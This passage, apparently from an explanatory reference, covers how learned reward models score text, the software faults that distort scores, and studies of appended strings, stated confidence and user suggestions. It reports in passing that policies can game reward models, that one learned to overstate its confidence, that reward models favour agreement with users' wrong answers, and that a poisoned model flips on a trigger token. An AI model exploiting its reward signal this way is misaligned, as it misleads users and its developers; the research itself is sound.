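# Unexplained scores from learned reward models, and why the end of a text can shift them

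## How a reward model turns text into a number

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers build reward models because they have no formula for much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or a sensible length. They collect human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the scores are sensible, but sometimes two almost identical texts get very different scores, and a few characters at the end can be enough to cause the difference.

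### Preference data

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt x, a response that a person preferred and a response that the same person rejected. To train OpenAI's early chat model InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

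The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to such rankings predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions against treating these labels as ground truth because people give them under time pressure and particular instructions, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A network fitted to the labels can learn any feature that regularly accompanied preferred responses, whether or not it was a good reason to prefer them.

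### From a language model to a score

Reward models start out as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes at each token a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. In an ordinary language model a last layer, the unembedding matrix, converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers who want a reward model remove that layer and put a much smaller one in its place, a linear head with a single output:

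r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the combined prompt and response, w is a list of weights of the same length as h, and b is a single constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, sums the products and adds b. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built their reward model this way and initialized the head's weights randomly. Training adjusts the head and usually the whole network beneath it, so h changes along with w.

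The reward model computes the score from the hidden state at the last token because the base models are causal. The hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so only the final one depends on the entire text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives example code for a standard reward model. The code finds the last real token in each sequence by counting the real tokens and ignoring the padding that brings short texts up to a common length. It then passes the final layer's hidden state at that token to the head. The last real token is typically an end-of-text token, a special token that marks the end of the sequence and carries no wording of its own.

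The head computes the score from the hidden state at the final position alone. If the second sentence of a response contains a factual error, the error can lower the score only if the layers before the head have carried information about it to that position. The hidden state also depends on the final token itself, which is one reason a missing or unexpected marker there can disturb the score.

The formula also shows why small edits can have large effects. For two texts A and B, the difference in score is w · (h_A − h_B), so an edit's effect depends only on how far it moves the final hidden state in the direction of w, not on how many characters it changes. An edit that a human reader would barely notice may move the state a long way in that direction.

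### Training on differences

Reward models usually learn from their comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. The model sets the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If people did prefer y₁, the loss for that pair is

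−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small.

Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, and people prefer the first. The margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's, is 1.0. The model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If people had preferred the second response, the margin would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus this probability, so the push is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. At a margin of 5, the push is below 0.01, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training.

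### The free constant

Nothing in this loss sets a target for any individual score. Take an arbitrary function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the added terms cancel:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss is therefore the same for r′ as for r, and so, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, are the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within a prompt. In the example above, scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss of 0.31. The constant may also differ from prompt to prompt, say +100 for a question about cooking and −40 for a question about tax. Training on comparisons gives a meaning to the margin between two answers to the tax question. It gives none to the gap between an answer about tax and an answer about cooking. A reward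 model of this kind is, in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "not an absolute measurement device". (Some reward models learn from numerical ratings instead, by minimizing the squared error. Those do not have the same freedom, because a shift away from the ratings raises the loss.)

Developers often choose a constant to add to every score. Ouyang and colleagues chose one that gave responses written by their labelers an average score of zero. But adding the same constant for all prompts leaves the score differences between prompts as arbitrary as before.

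*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, includes figures that show how large those differences can get. The team used one public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score three public preference datasets. The margins in the last column are calculated from the averages.

| Dataset | Average score, preferred responses | Average score, rejected responses | Margin |
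|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The rejected responses in the first dataset score higher on average than the preferred responses in the second. Some of this difference may reflect real quality, since the Arena responses are much longer and may well be more thorough. We can't tell how much from the scores alone, and Chang and colleagues advise comparing scores only within a row.

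Whether the free constant c(x) does any harm depends on how the score is used. Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, which removes c(x) exactly. But they also penalized long responses, only if the raw score was positive. Whether an overlong answer lost points therefore depended partly on where zero fell for that prompt, which the comparisons didn't determine.

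### Rewards without a scoring head

"Reward model" by itself usually means the design with a linear head, but language models can produce rewards in two other common ways.

A generative reward model keeps its vocabulary and outputs words. The reward may be the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, or a verdict it reaches after written reasoning. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that models that reason first are roughly a hundred times slower than scalar ones, which helps explain why scalar models remain in use.

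An implicit reward comes from a language model (the policy) that developers have tuned directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reward of a response y to a prompt x is β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the tuned model, π_ref is the model before tuning and β is a fixed scale. A response scores high if tuning has made it more probable. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit rewards and linear heads on the same data with the same loss and found that the implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response.

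### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy diverges from its starting model. They did this because a policy optimized too strongly for the score can produce responses that score well without being good.

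Best-of-n sampling also uses the scores, without further training. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use scores to filter data, for instance by discarding every training example below some threshold. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the free constant cancels. It does not cancel when a threshold is applied across many prompts, so the filter may keep or discard examples because of their prompts.

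By 2026, preference-trained reward models are used alongside two other sources of reward, automatic checks and rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses all three. Automatic checks compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run tests on a program. Rubrics break quality down into explicit criteria. An LLM judge (a language model that assesses responses using written instructions) applies the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as an addition to automatic checks and as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that lack such checks.

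Some developers now do without a scalar reward model. Every training prompt for the coding model Mellum 2 came with a programmatic test of correctness, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models even for tasks that are hard to check, and instead using the policy itself as a generative reward model guided by rubrics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference. This model has no linear head, but its developers still trained it on preference pairs, with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry loss.

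Other developers use scalar reward models in a narrower role. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which are learned models that score a finished response. The outcome models give steady, efficient signals, but a policy can exploit them more easily through superficial patterns. The generative models are harder to exploit this way but noisier. Chang and colleagues at Amazon saved their preference-trained reward model for the last of eight training stages, to minimize the time the policy spent training on a reward it could game. They also kept instruction-following prompts out of that stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met complicated constraints. The stage still raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended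 requests.

Less is public about the largest closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", but doesn't describe how training turns their choices into rewards.

### Two ends, and what counts as an irregularity

"The end of the prompt" can refer to two different places. For a chatbot user, the prompt is the message they typed, and it ends just before the response begins. For someone running a reward model, the prompt can mean everything the network reads: the user's message, the response, and the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the speakers' turns). That sequence ends after the response, at the position the head uses to compute the score.

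An edit to the end of the user's message changes x for every response to it. If the edit raises all their scores by the same amount, only c(x) changes and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the margins between responses change. An edit to the end of one response changes only that response's score, so the margin between it and a rival response changes by the same amount.

A scoring irregularity is a score difference that no difference in quality explains. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in a prompt and its two responses while keeping the meaning. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that ranked among the best on a standard test, then gave the higher score to the other response. Wu and colleagues mostly count these reversals, called ranking flips, rather than changes in raw scores, because an edit such as wrapping a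 response in quotation marks may deserve a slightly lower score. Adding the same quotation marks to both responses should not change their order.

A reward-model bias is an irregularity that recurs across many prompts and can be described in words. One appeared in production at OpenAI, where a reward signal meant to encourage a playful personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this tendency appeared in 76.2 percent of the datasets in its audit, but does not specify what kind of model produced the signal.

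## The end of the response: markers, truncation and closing statements

The head computes the score from the final position only, so the last token affects the score more directly than any other. Its encoding enters the network at that position, while earlier tokens can affect the position only through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in a reward model built from Llama 3.1. Depending on the layer, 60 to 89 percent of the attention went to two markers, which are special tokens at the start of the text and between the prompt and the response. The response itself received 6 to 20 percent. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, because the marker after the prompt may already hold information about the prompt, but these figures suggest that a missing marker could matter.

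The position matters a great deal too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI project on summarization, lists what the head of a small reward model outputs at each token of one summary. These are the last five tokens:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end-of-text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the head | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

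Only the last number is the score. Code that read the value two tokens too early would report −1.83. Scores from models of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.66 on the validation data, so this error would shift the score by one and a half standard deviations for the same summary.

An odd score can come from a software fault or from something the model learned about the words at the end of a response. Software faults are easier to find, and anyone studying what the model learned has to rule them out.

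### The RewardBench reproducibility study

RewardBench is a widely used test for reward models. It contains pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and its software measures how often a model gives that one the higher score. In 2024 a user ran the software on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with a model called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. The accuracy was 0.429 when the software processed one text at a time, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. The number of texts processed at once, called the batch size, should affect only speed. On a test set of 985 pairs, the difference between the lowest and highest accuracy is about 50 pairs.

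Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the maintainers looked for the cause. They found several problems, not all of them in their own code.

One check put five copies of the same text in a single batch. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, gave them scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the largest gap would mean that people prefer one copy to another, identical copy 68 percent of the time. A model based on GPT-NeoX passed the same check, scoring all five copies −1.1133. The maintainers blamed Hugging Face's transformers library, which most open reward models run on. The library had no working batch support for DeBERTa and gave no warning.

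Truncation caused a different problem. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, shortens any text that exceeds a set limit. With one Mistral-based reward model, it cut the ends off two of the five texts in a batch and left them without an end-of-text token, even though the setting that adds this token was on. The library takes the score at that token, so those two texts had no correct position for the score.

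The user had also run the Beaver model on raw text, without its chat template. Using the correct template raised the average score of the preferred responses from about 2.7 to 3.6, and that of the rejected responses from about 2.8 to 3.8. Accuracy changed much less because both averages rose by similar amounts. Someone comparing raw scores from the two runs could easily attribute the shift to the responses rather than the template.

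Many public reward models also had configuration files that declared more than one output, which left it unclear which number was the reward.

The maintainers turned truncation off, moved the padding from the end of each text to the beginning, and made the program print the average margin. Some variation remained. Most models compute with 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits, and changing the batch size can change how the rounding errors add up. Interconnects reports that using more precise numbers reduces the problem but does not remove it, and gives an expected error of 1 to 3 percent for most accuracy results.

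The post also suggests that this noise affects models with wide margins less. That is plausible for a single pair, since a small error can't reverse a large margin, but the post's retests give the idea little support. In three models with average margins of 2.64, 0.82 and −0.16, varying the batch size moved accuracy by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively.

### Finding the last token

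Padding on the left avoids some errors but exposes others. Lambert's example code finds the last token by counting the real tokens, which works only if the padding comes after the text. If four padding tokens come before a ten-token text, the text fills positions 5 to 14, but the count points to position 10, which holds the text's sixth token.

Other code finds the first padding token and takes the score from the token before it. This fails when developers also use the end-of-text token for padding, as many do. The first match is then the real end marker, so the score comes from the token before that marker. In the summary above, that would give 0.24 instead of 0.65.

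This kind of mistake does little harm if the training code made it too, because the model then learned to put its score at that position. It causes problems when training and later use read the score at different positions. Developers also don't all choose the same token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* cites a remark by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's newer systems take the score at a special reward token.

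In early 2025, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* corrected how transformers, the main library, finds the last real token in the class of models that includes most open reward models. The change missed at least one model, a biomedical one that still took an earlier token under left padding and returned "silently wrong logits and loss". Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* fixed that model in June 2026. Older installations keep the old behavior until someone updates them.

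When the code is correct, the side of the padding hardly matters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* found that the average score of its largest reward model differed by about 0.0005 between left and right padding. That is far smaller than the 0.77 gap between the scores of identical texts in the DeBERTa case, although larger differences on individual texts could cancel out in the average.

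### Unfinished responses

Even when the code is correct, some responses break off mid-sentence because developers usually cap response length during reinforcement learning to save computing time. Lambert warns that reward models then score texts unlike those they were trained on, and that the scores become unpredictable.

The cause is the training loss. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two finished responses using only the score at the last token of each. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can therefore minimize the loss and still give any value to an unfinished text. Their example is a model that ranks finished responses perfectly but whose scores for fragments are worthless, because it outputs zero at every token before the last.

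That theorem describes what the loss allows, and real networks need not behave so badly. But the summarization reward models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* showed something similar. Their outputs before the end-of-text token were almost always negative, whichever policy had written the summary. These models would therefore tend to give a summary cut off before that token a low score, largely regardless of its quality.

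Scores for fragments matter most in reward-guided text generation, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token. One such method, ARGS, adds a multiple of the reward model's score to the log-probability of each candidate token. With the reward model from the example above, the added score would not affect the choice of tokens until the last one.

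Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on fragments. They cut both responses of a pair to the same length and counted the fragment of the preferred response as preferred. The label is crude, since two responses may be equally good for the first 20 words, but with enough data the margin between the two scores comes to reflect how likely each fragment is to lead to the better response. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward, as measured by a separate reward model, rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36. Part of the gain came from a change in how the method picks tokens, since the average was 2.06 when it always took the top candidate, as ARGS does. In dialogue the improvement was smaller than the standard error.

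*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to score a fragment by its best possible continuation. Training alternates between the usual loss on finished pairs and a second loss that ties each fragment's score to the highest score reachable by adding one more token. A fragment that could end very well but usually ends badly would score high under this definition and low under that of Rashid and colleagues.

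Some reward models have training targets before the end of the response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which judge each step of the reasoning.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is simpler. The program replaces the reward model's score with a fixed low value for any response without an end-of-text token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large negative number such as −10. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to a current training library, sets a penalty of 1.0 for a missing end token.

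Giving unfinished responses a fixed score discourages them only if finished responses usually score higher, which isn't guaranteed because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. The Skywork model in the Amazon team's comparison gave the preferred responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23. On prompts like those, a fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses would reward a policy for never finishing.

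### Stated confidence

Some endings change the score even when the software works and the response is complete. Polite closings such as "Hope this helps!" and "Thank you. No problem!" affect some models. Researchers have studied confidence ratings more systematically.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each one. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3. An instruction before the prompt asked for a rating and explained the scale.

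One test compared two copies of each response, one with a high rating and the other with a low one. A reward model should favor the high rating on a good answer and the low rating on a bad one. The two models in the main experiment, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B (whose reward is implicit), consistently favored the high rating on both. Another test gave the better response in each pair the low rating and the worse response the high one. The worse response then won far more often than it had in the original pairs.

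Leng and colleagues found the same tendency, in varying strength, in every other reward model they tried. It weakened when they removed the instruction to give a rating, so part of the effect depends on that instruction. They also note that preference datasets seldom contain such ratings. That would explain why the models never learned to lower the score of a wrong answer that comes with a high rating, but not why they give higher scores to responses with high ratings.

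A policy can pick up the same habit. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with an ordinary reward model and measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The error ended up higher when the policy could earn reward by stating a confidence rating, whether or not the model reasoned in writing before it answered. When it answered directly, the error was 0.461 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.425 when no training prompt asked for a rating and rose to 0.548 when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts did. Accuracy in the second case was 0.441, so the error and accuracy add up to almost 1, as they would if the model gave itself ten out of ten nearly every time. When the model reasoned in writing first, the error rose from 0.444 to 0.473 without such training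 prompts and to 0.554 with them.

Newer reward models do somewhat better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of them close to the top of the current RewardBench ranking. They expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" because some models favor particular numbers. For each question they recorded which word gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the model ranked that answer first without a confidence rating. The two would be correlated if a model favored higher confidence on the questions it got right. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.18 for the Skywork model that the Amazon team used, and 0.001 for an older model based on DeBERTa.

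Fein and colleagues also put doubt at the start of an answer, with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer had this opening and the wrong one did not. Doubt therefore lowers scores at either end of a response, which suggests that the scores depend mainly on what the statement means. Neither team moved the same rating from the end to another place, so it is unclear how much the final position adds. Both teams weakened the preference.

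### Checking for a fault first

Four checks separate most software faults from learned reactions, and they take a few minutes.

1. Score the same text twice, then put several copies of it into one batch. All the scores should agree, apart from small rounding differences.
2. Score each text alone, in a batch of one with no padding. If the odd result disappears, the batch code or the padding caused it.
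3. Print the last few tokens that the model receives and the position from which the code takes the score. The end-of-text token should be there if training used one, truncation should not have removed it, and the position should match the one used in training.
4. Apply the model's own chat template and confirm that the model has a single output, or that the code selects the right one. Then score the original and the edited text again, and compare the difference with the variation from the first two checks. A gap of 0.02 means little if the batch size alone moves the score by 0.05.

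## Small changes to the end of the user's prompt

Every response to a prompt shares the end of the user's message, so a change there, unlike a change to the end of one response, can shift all the scores at once. How much harm this does depends mostly on whether the scores shift by similar amounts.

### Common shifts and ranking flips

In an invented example, responses A and B to the same prompt score 2.0 and 1.0. Someone adds a meaningless string to the end of the prompt and scores both responses again. The table shows two possible results.

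| | Score of A | Score of B | Margin (A − B) | Implied probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| With the string: common shift | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| With the string: ranking flip | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

In a common shift, both scores change by the same amount. A's score falls by five points in both cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart from A's score alone.

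If the string changes A's score by d_A and B's score by d_B, then

new margin = old margin + d_A − d_B

In the last row, this gives 1.0 − 5.0 + 3.0 = −1.0. The order flips easily when the margin is narrow. If A led by only 0.1 points, the order would flip once A lost more than 0.1 points relative to B.

A shift common to all responses to the same prompt cancels when a program compares them, just as the free constant does. Best-of-n sampling still picks A, and A is still 0.5 above the average in GRPO.

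The shift causes problems when a program compares the score with a fixed number. A data filter that keeps responses scoring above zero would keep both responses under the original prompt and discard both once the prompt ends with the string. A filter that ranks examples from many prompts and keeps the top half has a similar problem, because the string moves this prompt's responses down the list. A fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses would also be higher than both answers' scores after the shift.

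Training on comparisons does nothing to prevent common shifts, since they amount to a change in c(x).

A ranking flip also harms the comparisons. Best-of-n returns B, and reinforcement learning makes B more probable. In milder cases, the margin shrinks but keeps its sign. If the scores with the string were −3.0 and −3.2, A would still rank higher, but the implied probability would drop from 0.73 to 0.55, and A would be only 0.1 above the average in GRPO.

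A flip is a mistake only if the edit leaves people's preference unchanged. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) builds this condition into a formal definition. Let h be the score that people would give if anyone could measure it, let y_w be the better response and y_l the worse one, and mark the edited versions with a prime. The edit must satisfy

h(x, y_w) > h(x, y_l) and h(x′, y_w′) > h(x′, y_l′)

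The reward model r is unstable on this pair if some such edit produces

r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) but r(x′, y_w′) < r(x′, y_l′)

A random username easily meets the condition on h, but changing "greatest" to "worst" in a question does not, because people would then want a different answer.

### Appended strings in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues tried several additions of this kind on ten leading reward models, seven with a scoring head and three generative. They measured accuracy on pairs from RewardBench.

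One test appends a random Twitter handle, and another appends a random web address. Neither belongs to a real user or post. A third appends five phrases, each either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The fourth adds an instruction to ignore the text below, and then the better response in quotation marks.

These strings don't all go in the same place. The "true is true" phrases are added after the prompt and after both responses, so that test changes both the end of the prompt and the end of the response, which this reference treats separately. The handle and the web address may also be added in both places, since the method is described only as appending the string. The "ignore below" test changes only the prompt.

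The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. A minus sign means that the model got worse.

| Reward model | Twitter handle | Web address | "True is true" | "Ignore below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −1 | 0 | −3 | −19 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −2 | −2 | −7 | −8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | +2 | +3 | −5 | −29 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | +9 | +5 | +13 | +1 |
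| InternLM2-20B-reward | −1 | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −15 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (generative) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B (generative) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −11 |

No model lost more than two points from handles or web addresses. With the "true is true" phrases, six of the seven models with a scoring head lost between two and seven points, and the generative models lost at most one.

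QRM ranked only 71 percent of the unedited pairs correctly, against 85 percent or more for the other models, and the nonsense edit raised that to 83 percent. The low starting score is surprising because Wu and colleagues had picked QRM for its place near the top of the RewardBench ranking. It is worth ruling out a software fault before drawing strong conclusions from QRM's gains.

Accuracy also reflects only the net effect of flipped rankings. If a string makes a model reverse ten correct rankings and ten incorrect ones, accuracy doesn't change. The changes in the table are therefore lower limits on the share of rankings that flipped. At least 13 percent of QRM's rankings flipped when the phrases were there, and elsewhere in the table, rankings may have flipped in both directions even where the change is zero.

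The large losses come from the "ignore below" text, which took URM from 87 to 58 percent, not far above guessing. But this addition isn't neutral between the two responses. In one example, the user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and the better response is "Dolphin and shark." The edited prompt says to ignore some text and then quotes exactly that answer. Only the better response repeats what the user said to ignore, which could look like a failure to follow instructions. A careful human reader would see that the answer is still correct, so the flips are still mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about meaningless strings than the size of the losses suggests.

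Another version of this test puts the quoted answer before the question, with an instruction to ignore the text above. It lowered accuracy more in eight of the ten models, and by the same amount in one. The wording differs a little, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives no sign that the end of the prompt is especially sensitive.

Wu and colleagues also looked at raw scores. Some edits in their full set hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, as common shifts would. They mapped the scores to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so they would have missed shifts among very high or very low scores. For example, scores of 5 and 10 both map to values above 0.99. They warn that such changes could make reinforcement learning unstable, though for common shifts the danger depends on the algorithm and on whether the developers also use fixed thresholds.

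### Usernames and links after the prompt

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the end of the prompt more cleanly by adding a random username or web link after it and leaving both responses unchanged. One prompt became "How do I make escargot? @PIITyrDMES". They ran 26 reward models on pairs of chat responses and used the margin between each pair's scores to calculate the probability the model assigns to the better response. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't affect this probability, so any change in it comes from the margin.

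Twelve of the 26 models became significantly less confident in the better response with the username, and 13 did with the link. Chance alone would produce one or two in each test. The eleven models that lost confidence significantly in both tests all have a scoring head. Of the three generative models, one was affected by the username and another by the link. Neither of the two implicit reward models lost confidence significantly in either test.

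The base model alone doesn't determine the size of these effects. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the largest effects, 0.51 for the username and 0.53 for the link. URM-LLaMa-3-8B also started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but its effects were −0.02 and 0.03. The difference must come from the data or the training method.

These effect sizes are the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. They mostly measure how consistent a loss is, not how big it is. A model could have an effect size of 0.5 because its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.89 on most pairs, or because it fell much further on some of them.

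Comparing these results with reWordBench suggests that usernames and links mostly narrow margins and seldom reverse them. Three models whose confidence fell significantly in both of these tests also appear in the table above: GRM-Llama3-8B, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and InternLM2-20B. Handles and web addresses lowered the accuracy of each by at most two points. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different pairs. But Zang and colleagues also compared changes in confidence and accuracy on their own chat data, and the models whose confidence fell most were not reliably the ones whose accuracy changed most. The rank correlation across models was 0.33 for usernames and 0.04 for links.

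Few tests seem to change only the end of the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes another, in which a single meaningless token just before the assistant's turn reverses the preferences of a reward model deliberately trained on poisoned data. This shows that training can make a token in this position determine a reward model's ranking, but not how often ordinary training does anything similar.

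### When the user suggests an answer

Other additions to a prompt carry meaning, so some change in the scores may be right. Fein and colleagues tested prompts in which the user also suggests an answer. For each of five reward models, they kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a wrong or a right suggestion and counted how often the model favored the suggested answer.

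| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Fein and colleagues chose the questions so that every model ranked the correct answer first before the user suggested anything. Wrong suggestions then flipped the ranking in about 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though the models could answer the questions. Fein and colleagues treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

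All five figures in the right-hand column should be 100 percent, since the user is suggesting the answer that the model already ranked first. But DeBERTa stopped ranking the correct answer first in about 40 percent of these cases, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did so in 16 percent. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain this. Adding words seems to disturb these models' rankings regardless of what the words mean, and this probably also caused some of the flips after wrong suggestions. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never stopped ranking the correct answer first when the user had suggested it, so agreement is the likelier explanation for its 58 percent.

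When the user's suggestion is right, a higher score for the correct answer is partly justified. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it is probably Canberra, the response "Canberra" now also confirms the user's guess. The response "Sydney" is worse than before, because it steers the user away from a correct belief. A wider gap between the two scores therefore reflects a real change in quality.

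A user's suggestion is also evidence about the right answer. If a model is unsure and users are usually right, leaning toward what the user says will improve its accuracy. For each model, Fein and colleagues therefore left out the questions it had got wrong by itself, because following the user might be reasonable there.

That filter doesn't remove every such case. Suppose a reward model in effect gives Canberra a 70 percent probability of being the correct answer and Sydney 30 percent. It ranks Canberra first, so the question stays in the test. Now suppose the user suggests Sydney, and users choose correctly between these two cities 80 percent of the time. The odds for Canberra were 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. The suggestion multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, which gives 0.58, or a probability of about 37 percent. Favoring the user's answer would then be sensible, although the user is wrong. Some of the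 flips in the table could be of this kind, but we can't tell how many from the agreement rates alone.

Even so, developers have good reason to want the values in the left-hand column to be near zero, because a policy in training learns from the score whatever the reason behind it. If the reward model favors responses that agree with users, the policy gets higher scores by agreeing with them, including when it could have worked out the correct answer itself.

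Fein and colleagues describe the suggestion only as an addition to the user's message. Its effect presumably comes more from its content than from its position.

### Taking the question away

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how removing the whole prompt, rather than changing only its end, affects the rankings of four reward models for mathematics. These models learned to predict whether a solution is correct, so their scores are probabilities and have no free constant.

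The team generated 32 solutions to each question and measured how much editing the question changed the score. In one test, which they call truncation, they deleted the question and gave the reward model only the solution. In another, which they call shuffling, they paired each solution with a different question. They also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

Deleting the question moved the scores least. Pairing a solution with a different question moved them more, and changing the numbers in the question moved them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Changing a few digits in the prompt should move the score a lot, because it can make a correct answer wrong. For example, a correct count of the divisors of 196 is a wrong answer if the question asks about 200.

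The team also used the edited inputs for best-of-n selection. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from 8. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four mathematics tests.

| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Different question |
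|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
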